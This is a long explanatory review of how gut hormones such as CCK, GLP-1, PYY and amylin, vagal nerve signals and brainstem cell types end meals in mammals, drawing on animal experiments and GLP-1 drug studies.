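# How Hormonal and Neural Satiation Signals Switch Off Feeding in Mammals

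## What does it mean for hunger to switch itself off?

Mammals eat in meals. A hungry animal looks for food, eats for some minutes and stops, often with food still in front of it, and may not eat again for hours. It stops mostly because food in the mouth, stomach and intestine sets off nerve signals and releases hormones. These act on the brain, which lowers both the drive to eat and the reward that food brings. Physiologists have studied this process since the nineteenth century, first with surgery on dogs and more recently by recording from specific types of brain cell in mice as they eat.

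Zimmerman and Knight (2020) point out in *Layers of signals that regulate appetite* that eating and drinking are fast, while their effects on the body are slow. A thirsty animal can drink its fill in a few minutes, but the water takes tens of minutes to pass into the blood and restore fluid balance. An animal that kept drinking until then would drink far too much, and the same is true of eating. The brain therefore has to act on signals that arise before the body has absorbed the meal.

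### Minutes, hours and weeks

Hunger is an internal state that drives an animal to seek and consume something. Andermann and Lowell (2017), in *Towards a Wiring-Diagram Understanding of Appetite Control*, note that researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from how much an animal eats or how hard it will work for food, and in people also by asking. These measures don't reveal the cause, since a person may eat because a dessert is good or because they missed lunch. Andermann and Lowell treat hunger as an "intervening variable", a single quantity that links a shortage of energy to all the behaviour that follows from it. They argue that it also has a physical basis in the brain, citing cells called AgRP neurons, which are active when an animal is short of energy. When experimenters artificially activate these cells in a well-fed mouse, it eats intensely.

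Several processes turn this drive down, at very different speeds. Satiation is the process that ends a meal. It takes minutes and determines how big the meal is. Satiety is the state after a meal that delays the next one. It lasts for hours, until the signals from digestion and absorption fade and hunger returns, as *Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation* describes. Over weeks, appetite also shifts with the amount of body fat, partly through leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Small errors in intake add up over time. Tracy, Hazeltine and colleagues calculate in *The regulation of energy intake* that eating just 11 kilocalories too many a day adds a pound in a year.

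When researchers block cholecystokinin (CCK), a short protein that the intestine releases in response to nutrients, animals eat bigger but fewer meals, and according to Andermann and Lowell the day's total does not change. A treatment can therefore alter satiation, the process that ends a meal, without changing body weight. The field's terminology is loose, though, and many papers call the gut's meal-ending signals "satiety factors".

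### A tank that stops its own filling

Hunger switches itself off through negative feedback, in which the result of an action reduces the action that caused it. A toilet cistern works on the same basic principle. As water runs in, the level rises and lifts a float, which closes the inlet valve and stops the filling. The water level is an internal state variable, a quantity inside the system that changes what the system does next. In an animal, stomach volume and fat stores are internal state variables.

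If a long hose connects the valve to the tank, the float closes the valve only once the water reaches the top, and the water still in the hose makes the tank overflow. A meter at the valve can prevent this by measuring how much water passes and shutting the valve early. The meter provides an anticipatory signal, one that predicts a change before it happens. This signal is quick, but it overestimates how much water reaches the tank if the hose leaks, so a reliable design also needs the float. Andermann and Lowell make the same distinction for appetite, between "error detection" (the float) and "error prevention" (the meter).

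Zimmerman and Knight review experiments in which the food or water an animal swallowed drained out of its body. In 1856 Claude Bernard gave water to a thirsty dog with a surgical opening in its stomach, so the water ran out again. The dog drank until it was tired, rested, and started again. In the 1930s Roland Bellows and Edward Adolph measured this behaviour, which physiologists call sham drinking. Their dogs quickly drank a large volume, paused for 10 to 30 minutes, and then drank again. Bellows proposed that a fast signal from the mouth or throat quenches thirst for a while, and that a slower signal from elsewhere in the body makes the effect last. Henry Janowitz and Morton Grossman found much the same with food in 1949. Dogs whose food dropped out through an opening in the gullet eventually stopped eating, but they ate for more than four times as long as usual.

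The early signal to stop eating, which comes from food in the mouth, also wears off when animals sham feed day after day. This suggests that the animals had learned to stop early because food normally reaches the gut afterwards.

Unlike the cistern's valve, which closes gradually, a rat's feeding is usually either on or off. *Bang-Bang Control of Feeding* (Zanutto and Staddon, 2007) models rat meals as an on–off system. Eating starts when satiety signals fall below a threshold, and its effects raise those signals until eating stops. Because these effects are delayed, the rat eats in bouts with gaps between them.

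### One meal, from the first bite to the last

Taste and smell in the mouth give the earliest information about the food itself. The body prepares for the food by releasing saliva, digestive enzymes and some insulin before the animal swallows, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating*.

The stomach first relaxes to make room for food, so the pressure inside it dips briefly. As food builds up, the wall tightens and nerve endings in the muscle respond to the stretch. *The Phantom Satiation Hypothesis of Bariatric Surgery* cites studies from as early as 1911 on people with surgical openings into the gut, who felt distension when its muscle layer stretched but not when only the inner lining did. People who receive their nutrients through a vein often complain that they feel less satiated than after a meal.

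Some partly digested food moves into the small intestine while the animal is still eating. Scattered cells in the intestinal lining detect nutrients there and release short proteins called gut peptides, such as CCK. Some of these peptides travel to the brain in the blood, and others act on nearby nerve endings.

The vagus nerve is the main nerve carrying signals from the gut to the brainstem. About 80 percent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, according to *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* (Deng, Xin and colleagues, 2026). Some of the fibres from the gut respond to stretch, and others to substances that the intestinal lining releases when nutrients arrive.

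Nearly all of these signals end in the nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS), the brainstem area where signals from the mouth and gut first arrive. Cells in the NTS adjust the stomach's contractions and send signals to the rest of the brain. The brainstem can do a good deal on its own. Tracy and colleagues note that in rats whose brainstem no longer received input from the hypothalamus, food in the stomach could still make the next meal smaller.

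AgRP neurons are in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Their activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it has eaten anything, and rises again if the mouse does not eat. Nutrients in the stomach keep the activity low over the following minutes, roughly in proportion to their calories, and leptin adjusts it over longer periods. Zimmerman and Knight therefore describe these cells as combining information about future, current and past eating.

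Dopamine neurons in the midbrain affect how strongly an animal seeks, consumes and learns about rewards, and they also receive signals from the gut. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm in mice and gave them repeated access to a sweet, fatty liquid. Dopamine began to rise shortly before intact mice started to drink, but this early rise was absent in the operated mice. Zimmerman and Knight conclude that dopamine has no critical role in ending hunger and matters more for learning which foods are worth eating, and this experiment does not show otherwise.

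When a meal ends, much of the food is still in the stomach. In people, a balanced meal typically takes four to six hours to leave the stomach, and Sun and colleagues say hunger returns at around that time.

### What an experiment can count

"Switching off" can mean that an animal starts fewer meals, or that it starts just as many but ends each one sooner, eats more slowly, or gets less pleasure from the same food. *Acts of appetite* (Alcantara, Miranda Tapia and colleagues, 2022) divides feeding into seeking, eating and stopping, and traces partly different brain circuits for each.

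Researchers can measure the number and length of feeding bursts separately by using a sensor on a drinking spout to record every lick. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, used such records to find a difference between two types of NTS cell in mice that total intake would not have shown. When they activated PRLH neurons during licking, the bursts became shorter but no less frequent. When they activated GCG neurons for an hour before offering food, the mice started fewer bursts, but each was as long as usual.

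Researchers test motivation differently, usually by having an animal press a lever. In experiments by Onimus and colleagues, mice with cut vagus nerves pressed about as often as intact mice when one press earned food, but less often when it took five. Pleasure is harder to measure because animals cannot describe it. Researchers infer it from the length of licking bursts, which tend to be longer for tastier liquids, or from which of two bottles a mouse prefers.

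A sick, frightened or tired animal also eats less, and researchers cannot always distinguish this from satiation by behaviour alone. They therefore check whether a treatment stops drinking as well as eating. They also check whether the animal later avoids a flavour it tasted around the time of the treatment, which would suggest the treatment made it feel ill.

### How researchers record and change the signals

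Calcium rises inside nerve cells when they fire. In calcium imaging, researchers give chosen cells a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and watch individual cells through a small implanted lens. Fibre photometry uses the same kind of protein but collects the light through an optical fibre, so it shows only the combined activity of a group of cells. Both are a large improvement on staining dead brain tissue for Fos, a protein that builds up in active cells, because staining gives only one reading per animal, averaged over tens of minutes.

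In optogenetics, researchers give a chosen cell type a light-sensitive protein and shine light on the cells through an implanted fibre. The light turns the cells on or off, depending on the protein. This method can show that a cell type is able to change eating, but steady artificial stimulation may be nothing like the cells' natural firing pattern.

A gene knockout removes a gene, usually from the start of life, so the animal never makes a particular hormone or receptor. If the animal's eating doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because other systems can take over during development. Tracy and colleagues report that mice without the receptor for GLP-1, another gut peptide, eat normally, yet drugs that block the receptor increase eating.

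Intragastric infusion, the reverse of sham feeding, delivers food into the stomach through a tube. Because the food bypasses the mouth, the method shows how the gut can affect feeding without taste. Janowitz and Grossman infused dogs with about 43 percent of their normal meal and offered them food 20 minutes later. The dogs ate 41 percent less, which almost exactly made up for the infusion.

### Why the evidence comes from mice and rats

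Most of these methods require brain surgery, and several require genetically altered animals, so nobody can do comparable experiments in people. Laboratories have many mouse lines in which one type of brain cell carries a genetic tag, which lets researchers target a sensor or a light-sensitive protein to that type alone. Andermann and Lowell consider this especially useful for studying appetite, because the cells in and around the hypothalamus differ so much in the genes they use.

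Rodents and humans clearly share some of these mechanisms. People born without leptin overeat and become severely obese, as do mice with the same defect. But rodent studies cannot establish how much these signals matter in an ordinary human meal. People put off eating until the lunch break or keep eating well past satiation, and *Deciphering obesity* argues that such habits and pleasures may significantly override the body's signals. Alcantara and colleagues accept that a laboratory cannot faithfully reproduce many of the social influences on eating.

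Levitsky, Barre and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Physiological Theories*, go much further and challenge the belief that human eating is part of a physiological system for regulating energy stores. In their account, the two main theories of this kind, one based on blood glucose and the other on body fat, looked promising at first but fared badly as more data came in. The leptin cases are difficult to reconcile with a complete rejection of physiology, but they are rare and extreme, and they do little to explain why a healthy person stops eating.

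## Which signals from the gut end a meal?

Within about ten minutes of starting to eat, a rat stops, grooms itself briefly and usually goes to sleep. Gibbs, Young and Smith (1973), in *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas*, defined satiety as this whole sequence and wrote that its physiological basis was unknown. The two main explanations at the time for why a meal ends were that the brain starts to use more glucose and that the stomach fills and stretches. Smith and Gibbs (2014), in *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation*, recall that they had just found evidence against the glucose theory and doubted that stretch was the only mechanism. They turned to gut hormones, which food releases before the animal stops eating.

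### Eating with an open stomach

After finding that injections of CCK made rats eat less, Gibbs and Smith asked whether rats would eat more if food could not release the body's own CCK from the intestine. They used sham feeding, in which liquid food drained out of the body through an open tube in the stomach instead of stretching the stomach or passing into the intestine. In 1974, Young, Gibbs, Smith and colleagues reported that rats with open tubes did not stop eating during a two-hour test after 17 hours without food.

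Monkeys behave in much the same way. Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, gave four monkeys liquid food after an overnight fast. With their stomach tubes closed, the monkeys took 85 percent of their food in the first ten minutes, then groomed, looked around and appeared to sleep. With the tubes open, they started at the same speed but kept going, rarely pausing for more than a minute, and swallowed 2.9 times their usual amount in 40 minutes. Since the starting speed was the same, opening the tube had apparently removed whatever normally slows them down, rather than making them hungrier.

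Rats swallow roughly a normal amount the first time they sham feed, and their intake grows only with repeated tests, according to *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet*. As the learned signal from the mouth wears off, only feedback from further down the gut can keep meals at their normal size.

An open stomach tube keeps food from stretching the stomach and from reaching the intestine. To separate these effects, Gibbs and colleagues gave the monkeys a second tube in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. When they opened only this tube, about a third of the food stayed in the stomach but little could build up in the intestine, and the monkeys still overate. X-rays of two monkeys that had eaten food mixed with barium showed that a good deal of it had reached the duodenum by the time the monkeys stopped eating, so signals from there could arise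 in time to end the meal.

Gibbs and Smith's group infused liquid food into the duodenum of rats while they were sham feeding, with nothing stretching the stomach. The rats stopped eating, groomed and rested as they would after a normal meal.

### Volume in the stomach, nutrients in the intestine

The stomach helps end a meal mainly by responding to volume. Researchers have shown this in rats by closing the stomach's exit with an inflatable cuff. *Review on the Regional Effects of Gastrointestinal Luminal Stimulation on Appetite* describes experiments in which salt water infused into a closed stomach reduced eating about as much as a nutrient solution did. With the exit closed, stretch alone can end a meal, but only after the animal has eaten more than it normally would. In an ordinary meal, stretch works together with signals from the mouth and intestine.

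Sun and colleagues describe two types of stretch-sensing vagal fibre in mice, one mostly in the stomach wall and the other in the intestinal wall. Artificially stimulating either type makes a mouse stop eating. The stomach fibres carry the receptor for GLP-1, which is confusing because their main job seems to be sensing stretch. Cutting the vagus below the diaphragm greatly weakens the effect of stomach stretch on eating. Deng and colleagues caution that these operations vary in how completely they cut the nerve, and that other nerves may carry part of the signal.

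The intestine responds more to what the food contains. Its hormone-releasing (endocrine) cells have transporters and receptors for particular nutrients. *Reappraising the role of the vagus nerve in GLP‐1‐mediated regulation of eating* (Brierley and de Lartigue, 2021) explains how glucose makes L cells release the hormone GLP-1. A transporter brings glucose into the cell together with sodium ions. The sodium changes the voltage across the cell's membrane, which makes the cell release its stored GLP-1. The gut has to digest fat before it can trigger this release, and drugs that block fat digestion reduce the GLP-1 released after a fatty meal.

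Gut endocrine cells release hormones into the blood and surrounding tissue, but they also have a faster way to signal to the brain. They form synapses with some vagal endings and signal to them with the neurotransmitter glutamate, according to Nowacka, Śniegocki and Ziółkowska (2025), in *Vagal Oxytocin Receptors as Molecular Targets in Gut–Brain Signaling*.

It is hard to tell how much each route matters in a normal meal. A blood sample shows how much hormone reached the blood, but not how much reached a nerve ending next to the cell that released it. Steinert, Feinle-Bisset and colleagues (2017), in *Ghrelin, CCK, GLP-1, and PYY(3-36)*, consider local signalling likely but say researchers lack methods to establish whether its effects occur at the body's own hormone levels.

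Researchers test a hormone in several ways before accepting it as a natural meal-ending signal. Eating should release the hormone. Giving an animal about as much as eating releases should quickly make its meal smaller without making the animal ill. Blocking the hormone should make meals larger.

### CCK makes meals smaller but more frequent

CCK comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. Cells in the upper small intestine release it in response to fat and protein, and its level in the blood peaks about 15 minutes after a meal, according to *Relationship between gut hormones and glucose homeostasis after bariatric surgery*. CCK acts largely on vagal endings that carry the CCK1 receptor. In rats, cutting the vagus in the abdomen can completely block the effect of injected CCK on eating.

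Gibbs, Young and Smith ran the first major test on 120 male rats and reported it in *Cholecystokinin decreases food intake in rats* (1973). They injected partly purified CCK into the abdomen of hungry rats just before offering food. The rats ate less, and higher doses had a larger effect, whether the food was solid or liquid. A synthetic eight-amino-acid fragment of CCK had the same effect, so an impurity in the extract was unlikely to be responsible.

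CCK also ended sham feeding. After an injection, rats whose food drained out through open stomach tubes stopped eating, then groomed and rested as usual, even though their stomachs had not filled. CCK's slowing of stomach emptying therefore can't fully explain how it ends a normal meal.

Injection experiments show only the effects of added CCK. Gibbs and Smith raised monkeys' own CCK by putting the amino acid L-phenylalanine into their stomachs, and the monkeys took in fewer calories over the next three hours. The same volume of its mirror-image form, D-phenylalanine, which does not release CCK, did not reduce intake. L-phenylalanine may well have other effects, so experiments that block CCK are more convincing. *Blockade of type A, but not type B, CCK receptors postpones satiety* describes monkeys that pulled a lever for food pellets during a daily four-hour session. Devazepide, which blocks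 the CCK1 (type A) receptor, raised their intake by up to 47 percent, mainly by making the first meal larger and longer.

A treatment that shrinks every meal may not cause steady weight loss, because the animal can compensate by eating more often. In *Cholecystokinin persistently suppresses meal size but not food intake in free-feeding rats*, West, Fey and Woods (1984) connected rats to computer-controlled pumps that infused a small volume of liquid into the abdomen at the start of each meal. For four days the liquid was salt water, which changed nothing. For the next six days it contained CCK. Meals shrank by at least 44 percent and stayed small, but the rats ate more often, and by the fourth day of CCK their total intake was back to normal.

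West and colleagues report that the number of meals rose by 162 percent or more. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because eating meals 44 percent smaller 2.62 times as often would bring total intake to almost one and a half times normal. An increase *to* 162 percent of normal would fit better, since total intake would then be about 90 percent of normal.

The rats lost an average of 12.4 grams on the first day of CCK infusions, though some of this may have been because their guts held less food. They then grew at their usual rate, staying slightly lighter for a few days, and quickly regained the lost weight when the infusions stopped.

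Daily intake is the number of meals multiplied by their average size:

daily intake = meals per day × average meal size

CCK made the rats' meals smaller, and they compensated by eating more often. CCK was still reducing meal size on the sixth day, so the rats were not compensating because it had lost its effect. A signal that only ends meals can't determine body weight unless something also stops the animal from eating more often. *Infusion of cholecystokinin between meals into free-feeding rats* found that the effect on meal size also lasted in a later experiment, with meals 29.9 percent smaller throughout. In that experiment, infusing CCK between meals at first kept the rats from eating more often to compensate, but it did not make the gaps between meals longer than normal, and by the last day total intake had again recovered.

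### GLP-1 and its long-acting copies

L cells, which secrete GLP-1, are sparse at the top of the small intestine and most common near its end and in the colon. Blood levels of GLP-1 are low during fasting and rise three- to fourfold after a meal, mainly in response to fat and carbohydrate. Glucose infused into a vein does not produce this rapid rise, so the gut must detect the nutrients.

In rodents, GLP-1 rises within minutes of eating and again after 30 to 60 minutes. Brierley and de Lartigue conclude that the relatively few L cells in the upper gut are responsible for both rises, at least in mice. When researchers removed the gene for GLP-1 from L cells in the lower gut only, neither rise changed, but removing it from the upper gut as well abolished both. Physiologists had long assumed that the second rise came when food reached the many L cells in the lower gut.

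An enzyme called DPP-4 breaks down natural GLP-1 so quickly that half of it disappears from the blood in under two minutes. More than half is inactive by the time it reaches the vein leading from the gut to the liver, and less than a fifth of the active hormone leaves the liver. GLP-1 released by a meal therefore probably acts mostly on vagal endings close to where it is released. Cutting the vagus in rodents abolishes the effect of GLP-1 injected into the abdomen, and people who have had the nerve cut don't show the usual response to GLP-1 either. A GLP-1 receptor blocker given outside the brain also stops injected GLP-1 from reducing eating, but a blocker put into the brain does not.

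Whether the body's own gut GLP-1 is important for ending meals is less clear. Mice that cannot make GLP-1 in their intestines handle glucose poorly but eat a normal total amount and have a normal weight. However, the West experiment showed that total intake can stay the same while meals change a great deal, and nobody explicitly tested satiation in the mice lacking intestinal GLP-1. Evidence for a natural role comes from D-allulose, a rare sugar that raises GLP-1 near the gut without raising other gut hormones. It briefly reduces eating in normal mice but not in mice without the GLP-1 receptor.

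Semaglutide is a synthetic version of GLP-1 that activates the same receptor but resists breakdown by DPP-4, and it lasts long enough for people to take it once a week. Overweight adults lose more than 15 percent of their weight after more than a year on it, mainly because they eat less, according to *Brainstem GLP-1 neurons modulate physiological satiation and drive sustained weight loss*. CCK had no comparable effect on weight, even when rats received it at every meal. Unlike the natural GLP-1 signal during a meal, semaglutide stays in the body between meals, and much of it acts at different sites.

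GLP-1 drugs and the natural hormone GLP-1 share a receptor, but there is little evidence that they normally work through the same cells. Long-acting GLP-1 drugs do not reduce food intake in mice whose brain cells lack the receptor, or when researchers put a receptor blocker into the brain. Liraglutide, an older drug of this type, still works after researchers remove the receptor from a group of nerve cells that includes those of the vagus nerve. These drugs seem to act mainly on the few parts of the brain that substances in the blood can easily reach.

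Sun and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers silenced the vagal fibres that carry the GLP-1 receptor. This weakened the effect of CCK but not that of liraglutide. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that CCK, rather than GLP-1, directly activates these fibres. However, liraglutide is a poor substitute for natural GLP-1 here, since it can reduce eating through the brain whether or not the fibres respond to GLP-1.

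The separation is not complete. Albiglutide and dulaglutide, two larger GLP-1 drugs that enter the brain less easily, lose part of their benefit when the same nerve cells lack the receptor. Natural GLP-1 can also act on the brainstem if researchers infuse it into the liver's main vein at four to five times its level after a meal. Levels can get that high after some weight-loss operations. At ordinary levels, too little of the hormone seems to reach the brainstem.

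A small group of neurons in the brainstem also makes GLP-1. Semaglutide also works without these neurons. *Signaling pathways in obesity* cites experiments in which the drug still lowered body weight after researchers destroyed them.

Slowing the natural hormone's breakdown might also strengthen its signal. Sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, slows it by blocking DPP-4, but Zheng, Pettus and colleagues (2026) note in *ARD-101, a gut-restricted TAS2R agonist, reduces hunger in adults* that the drug alone generally does not change people's weight. This fits the idea that the weight-loss drugs are powerful because they reach brain cells that the natural hormone mostly misses. Sitagliptin is not a clean test of this idea, though, because DPP-4 also acts on another gut hormone, PYY.

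### PYY and the failed replications

L cells release PYY along with GLP-1. The enzyme DPP-4, which also inactivates GLP-1, then cuts two amino acids off one end of PYY. This leaves PYY3-36, the form that reduces eating. PYY3-36 acts mainly on the Y2 receptor, which is present on vagal endings and in the hypothalamus.

PYY is slower than CCK. *The Gut Hormone Peptide YY Regulates Appetite* reports that PYY in the blood starts to rise within 15 minutes of eating and plateaus at around 90 minutes, with a higher peak after a meal with more calories. Levels can stay raised for up to six hours. Most meals end well before the peak, so the PYY in the blood is better suited to delaying the next meal than to ending the current one.

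In 2002 Rachel Batterham and colleagues reported that injections of PYY3-36 made rodents eat less and gain less weight. Infusions into a vein also made people eat less. In a follow-up study of 12 obese and 12 lean volunteers, the infusion reduced appetite by about 30 percent. The obese volunteers seemed to respond as well as the lean ones, which was promising because obese people respond poorly to some other appetite-reducing hormones.

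Tschöp, Castañeda and Joost (2004) then reported, in *Does gut hormone PYY3–36 decrease food intake in rodents?*, that they and their colleagues could not reproduce the rodent result and did not know why. According to *The Function of Gastrointestinal Hormones in Obesity*, the failures covered about 1,000 rodents in 12 laboratories. One possible reason is stress, because rodents that are not used to handling and injections already eat less, which leaves less room for PYY to reduce their eating. The time of day and the length of the fast before the test also matter.

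Several other groups did find the effect, and it disappears in mice without the Y2 receptor, so it is probably real but easy to miss. Studies of mice that cannot make PYY also suggest that the body's own PYY helps protein satisfy hunger, according to *The Hormonal Control of Food Intake*.

### Amylin comes from the pancreas

Amylin comes from the pancreas, so it is not strictly a gut hormone. The cells that release insulin release amylin with it, mostly in response to glucose, and blood levels of the two hormones rise and fall together. Amylin reduces eating, slows the emptying of the stomach and limits the release of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Le Foll and Lutz (2026), in *Amylin*, describe amylin as controlling how fast nutrients enter the blood, while insulin controls how the body then uses them.

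CCK and natural GLP-1 depend heavily on the vagus, but amylin does not need it. Amylin travels in the blood to the area postrema, a small region beside the NTS where the barrier between blood and brain is unusually leaky. Damage to this region in rats largely removes amylin's effect on eating. Mice lacking two of the proteins that make up amylin's receptors do not respond to it. The pathways still meet in the NTS, where amylin strengthens the effect of CCK.

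Amylin also shows why studies of animals that have lacked a hormone since birth need careful interpretation. Mice that cannot produce amylin develop fewer connections between the area postrema and the NTS, and the deficit lasts into adulthood. If such a mouse eats abnormally, the cause could be the lack of amylin during meals or the reduced connections.

Rodents given amylin continually lose weight, partly because they eat less. In rats treated with cagrilintide, a long-acting version of amylin, about a quarter of the weight loss seems to come from burning more energy. Le Foll and Lutz doubt that this effect would fully carry over to people, who rely much less on heat-producing brown fat.

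### Is it satiation, or just a large dose and nausea?

Many of these experiments use more hormone than a meal would release. A large dose can reach receptors that the natural hormone never reaches, as with GLP-1 in the brainstem, or act through a different nerve pathway. Martin Alonso, Cork and colleagues reduced the number of Y2 receptors on vagal sensory nerves and found that the vagus carries PYY's effect at natural levels but not at drug-like doses (*The vagus nerve mediates the physiological but not pharmacological effects of PYY3-36*). A high-dose experiment might therefore correctly show that PYY reduces eating but mislead researchers about how it normally does so.

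Matching a hormone's level in the blood does not fully solve the problem, because nerve endings near the cells that release it may normally receive much more. In an early experiment on people, a slow infusion of CCK, meant to imitate its effects during digestion, made them eat more, while a rapid injection made them eat less. Results from infusions alone might have led researchers to doubt that CCK ends human meals.

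Receptor blockers avoid this difficulty because they add no hormone. If an animal eats a larger meal after receiving one, its own hormone was probably limiting the meal. The devazepide experiment is therefore stronger evidence than any injection of CCK. CCK receptor blockers also make people hungrier and their meals larger. The same kind of experiment is harder to interpret for GLP-1. Putting a blocker into the brain increases eating, but the GLP-1 it blocks may come from neurons in the brain rather than from the gut.

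CCK might also reduce eating by causing nausea, so Gibbs and Smith ran both of the usual tests for illness. At doses that reduced eating, CCK did not change how much water thirsty rats drank, and rats did not learn to avoid the taste of saccharin. Both tests might miss mild discomfort, but that could not explain why monkeys eat more when researchers block CCK.

The evidence that PYY can reduce eating without making people ill is weaker. In an eight-hour infusion study of healthy men, *Effects of Peptide YY on the Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Axis in Healthy Men* reports more nausea with PYY than with a placebo infusion, though it was mild, at about 2 on a 10-point scale. *Obesity Pharmacotherapy* describes a trial of a PYY nasal spray for obesity in which people on the low dose lost about as much weight as those on placebo, while 60 percent of those on the high dose dropped out because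 of nausea and vomiting. The spray may have caused a sudden spike of the hormone in the blood, which an infusion avoids. The 30 percent effect in the volunteers occurred without reported nausea, so sickness does not explain all the human results, but the gap between a dose that works and one that makes people ill seems narrow.

Semaglutide often causes nausea too. Rats cannot vomit, but they eat more clay when they are ill, so researchers use clay intake to measure nausea. *The locus coeruleus contributes to the anorectic, nausea, and autonomic physiological effects* reports that blocking GLP-1 receptors in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region, made rats on semaglutide eat more food and less clay. The drug's effects on appetite and nausea therefore share at least one site in the brain, but this does not show that nausea causes the weight loss. Among people taking exenatide, an earlier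 GLP-1 drug, those with the worst nausea do not consistently lose the most weight, and doses too low to cause nausea still reduce weight.

Amylin provides some of the best evidence that an animal can eat less without feeling sick. In rodents, a group of brainstem cells containing the signalling molecule CGRP contributes to illness-like behaviour. Amylin does not need these cells to reduce eating. GLP-1 activates them, which may be why GLP-1 drugs cause more nausea than amylin-based drugs.

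## Which brain cells bring a meal to a stop?

A rat does not need its forebrain to end a meal. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren (1978) studied decerebrate rats, whose brainstem had been surgically cut off from the forebrain, which includes the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the cortex. The brainstem still receives signals from the mouth and gut, and still controls the muscles for licking and swallowing. But in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren report that decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom. They never approach food, so researchers keep them alive by tube feeding.

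To measure a meal in a decerebrate rat, researchers run liquid food into its mouth until it stops swallowing. Grill and Kaplan (2002) review the results in *The Neuroanatomical Axis for Control of Energy Balance*. Decerebrate rats swallow sugar solution in the normal rhythm and reject bitter quinine. If the solution drains out through an open stomach tube, they take much more of it, just as intact rats do. CCK injections reduce intake about as much in decerebrate rats as in intact ones.

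### Full stomachs and long fasts

In the 1978 experiment, hungry decerebrate rats accepted a taste that they had rejected when sated, which suggested that the brainstem alone could also respond to a fast. Grill and other colleagues later doubted this, because the sated rats had received food directly into the stomach just before the test. That food might have made the sated rats eat less, even if the fast did not make the hungry rats eat more.

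The later experiment therefore added rats that had not fasted but had empty stomachs. Both intact and decerebrate rats ate more with an empty stomach than with a full one. After a fast, intact rats ate twice as much as they did with an empty stomach alone, but decerebrate rats ate no more than they did with an empty stomach alone. In another test, researchers left out the second of three daily meals for a week. Intact rats compensated by eating more at the other two, while decerebrate rats did not and steadily lost weight.

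Gerard Smith, who had worked on CCK with Gibbs, proposed a division of labour that fits these results. The brainstem handles what he called direct controls, the signals that food produces by touching the mouth, stomach and intestine. The forebrain handles indirect controls, such as the body's energy reserves, and adjusts how strongly the brainstem responds to food.

Grill and Kaplan warn against concluding that the brainstem cannot detect an energy shortage. The brainstem has receptors for leptin, and rats ate less in the 24 hours after the researchers put leptin into the fluid-filled space beside it. The surgery may also disable brainstem cells that work normally in an intact animal. In decerebrate rats, one hunger-inducing compound activated the NTS but not the parabrachial nucleus, a nearby brainstem area that responds to it in intact rats. Decerebrate rats therefore provide good evidence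 of what the brainstem can do alone, but a missing response is weaker evidence that the brainstem lacks an ability.

### A signal that builds up

In the standard account, the stomach stretches and the intestine releases more hormones as an animal eats, so the vagus nerve increasingly excites cells in the NTS. Once these cells are active enough, the animal stops eating. *Central Neurocircuits Regulating Food Intake in Response to Gut Inputs* traces the signal from the NTS to CGRP cells in the parabrachial nucleus and then to the central amygdala. Roman, Derkach and Palmiter (2016), in *Genetically and functionally defined NTS to PBN brain circuits mediating anorexia*, found two types of NTS cell that directly excite the CGRP cells. Mice ate less when the researchers activated either type.

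Decerebrate rats still end their meals normally, even though the surgery separates the parabrachial nucleus from the amygdala. The amygdala may help an intact animal stop eating, but gut feedback can end a meal without it.

The evidence for a gradual build-up in the NTS came mostly from Fos staining, brain slices and anaesthetised animals, none of which could show what individual cells do while an animal eats. The NTS lies at the very back of the brain, where the animal's movements blur the image from an implanted lens. Ly and colleagues solved this in mice by holding the head still and restraining the lower body.

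### PRLH cells follow the mouth, GCG cells follow the gut

Ly and colleagues first compared two types of NTS cell that reduce eating without making mice ill. When they infused a liquid diet into the stomach, PRLH cells behaved as the standard account predicts. Their activity began to rise after about three and a half minutes, tracked the amount infused, and peaked several minutes after the infusion ended.

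When mice drank the same liquid, PRLH cells responded within seconds and quietened soon after each burst of licking. They responded no more strongly late in the meal than at the start. Their activity matched the amount swallowed in the previous ten seconds much more closely than it matched the total swallowed. The calorie-free sweetener sucralose activated them when mice drank it, but not when it went straight into the stomach. In mice with a greatly reduced sense of taste, the response to drinking glucose almost disappeared.

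PRLH cells seem to slow eating by making food briefly less attractive. Researchers gave mice two identical bottles and used light to stimulate the cells whenever a mouse licked the one it preferred. That bottle's share of the licks fell from about 80 percent to 2 percent, but the mice drank as much in total as before. Stimulating the cells between bursts of licking had no effect, even though the mice received ten times as many pulses of light.

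The activity of GCG cells, which make GLP-1 inside the brain, tracks the total amount eaten much more closely. These cells began to respond several seconds after the first lick, took more than two minutes to reach half their peak, and stayed active for the rest of the half-hour session. After mice had eaten solid food for ten minutes, the amount eaten accounted for 85 percent of the variation in how active the cells remained. The cells responded in much the same way whether food arrived by mouth or by tube. Pumping air into the stomach activated them but injecting CCK did not, so they seem to respond mainly to stretch.

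Stimulating GCG neurons for an hour before a meal reduced the amount mice drank from 2.5 to 0.8 millilitres, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. This shows that GCG activity can produce lasting satiety. Establishing whether a normal meal depends on it would require silencing experiments.

### Food by mouth and food by tube

PRLH and GCG cells are two of the many cell types in the NTS. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, a preprint revised in February 2026, Ly, Yi and colleagues (2025) recorded individual cells across the whole excitatory population, which includes every NTS type known to reduce eating. They infused one millilitre of liquid diet, about the size of a moderate meal, into the stomach over ten minutes. This activated 53 percent of the cells. Their activity took about three minutes to reach half its peak and stayed high for tens of minutes after the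 infusion ended.

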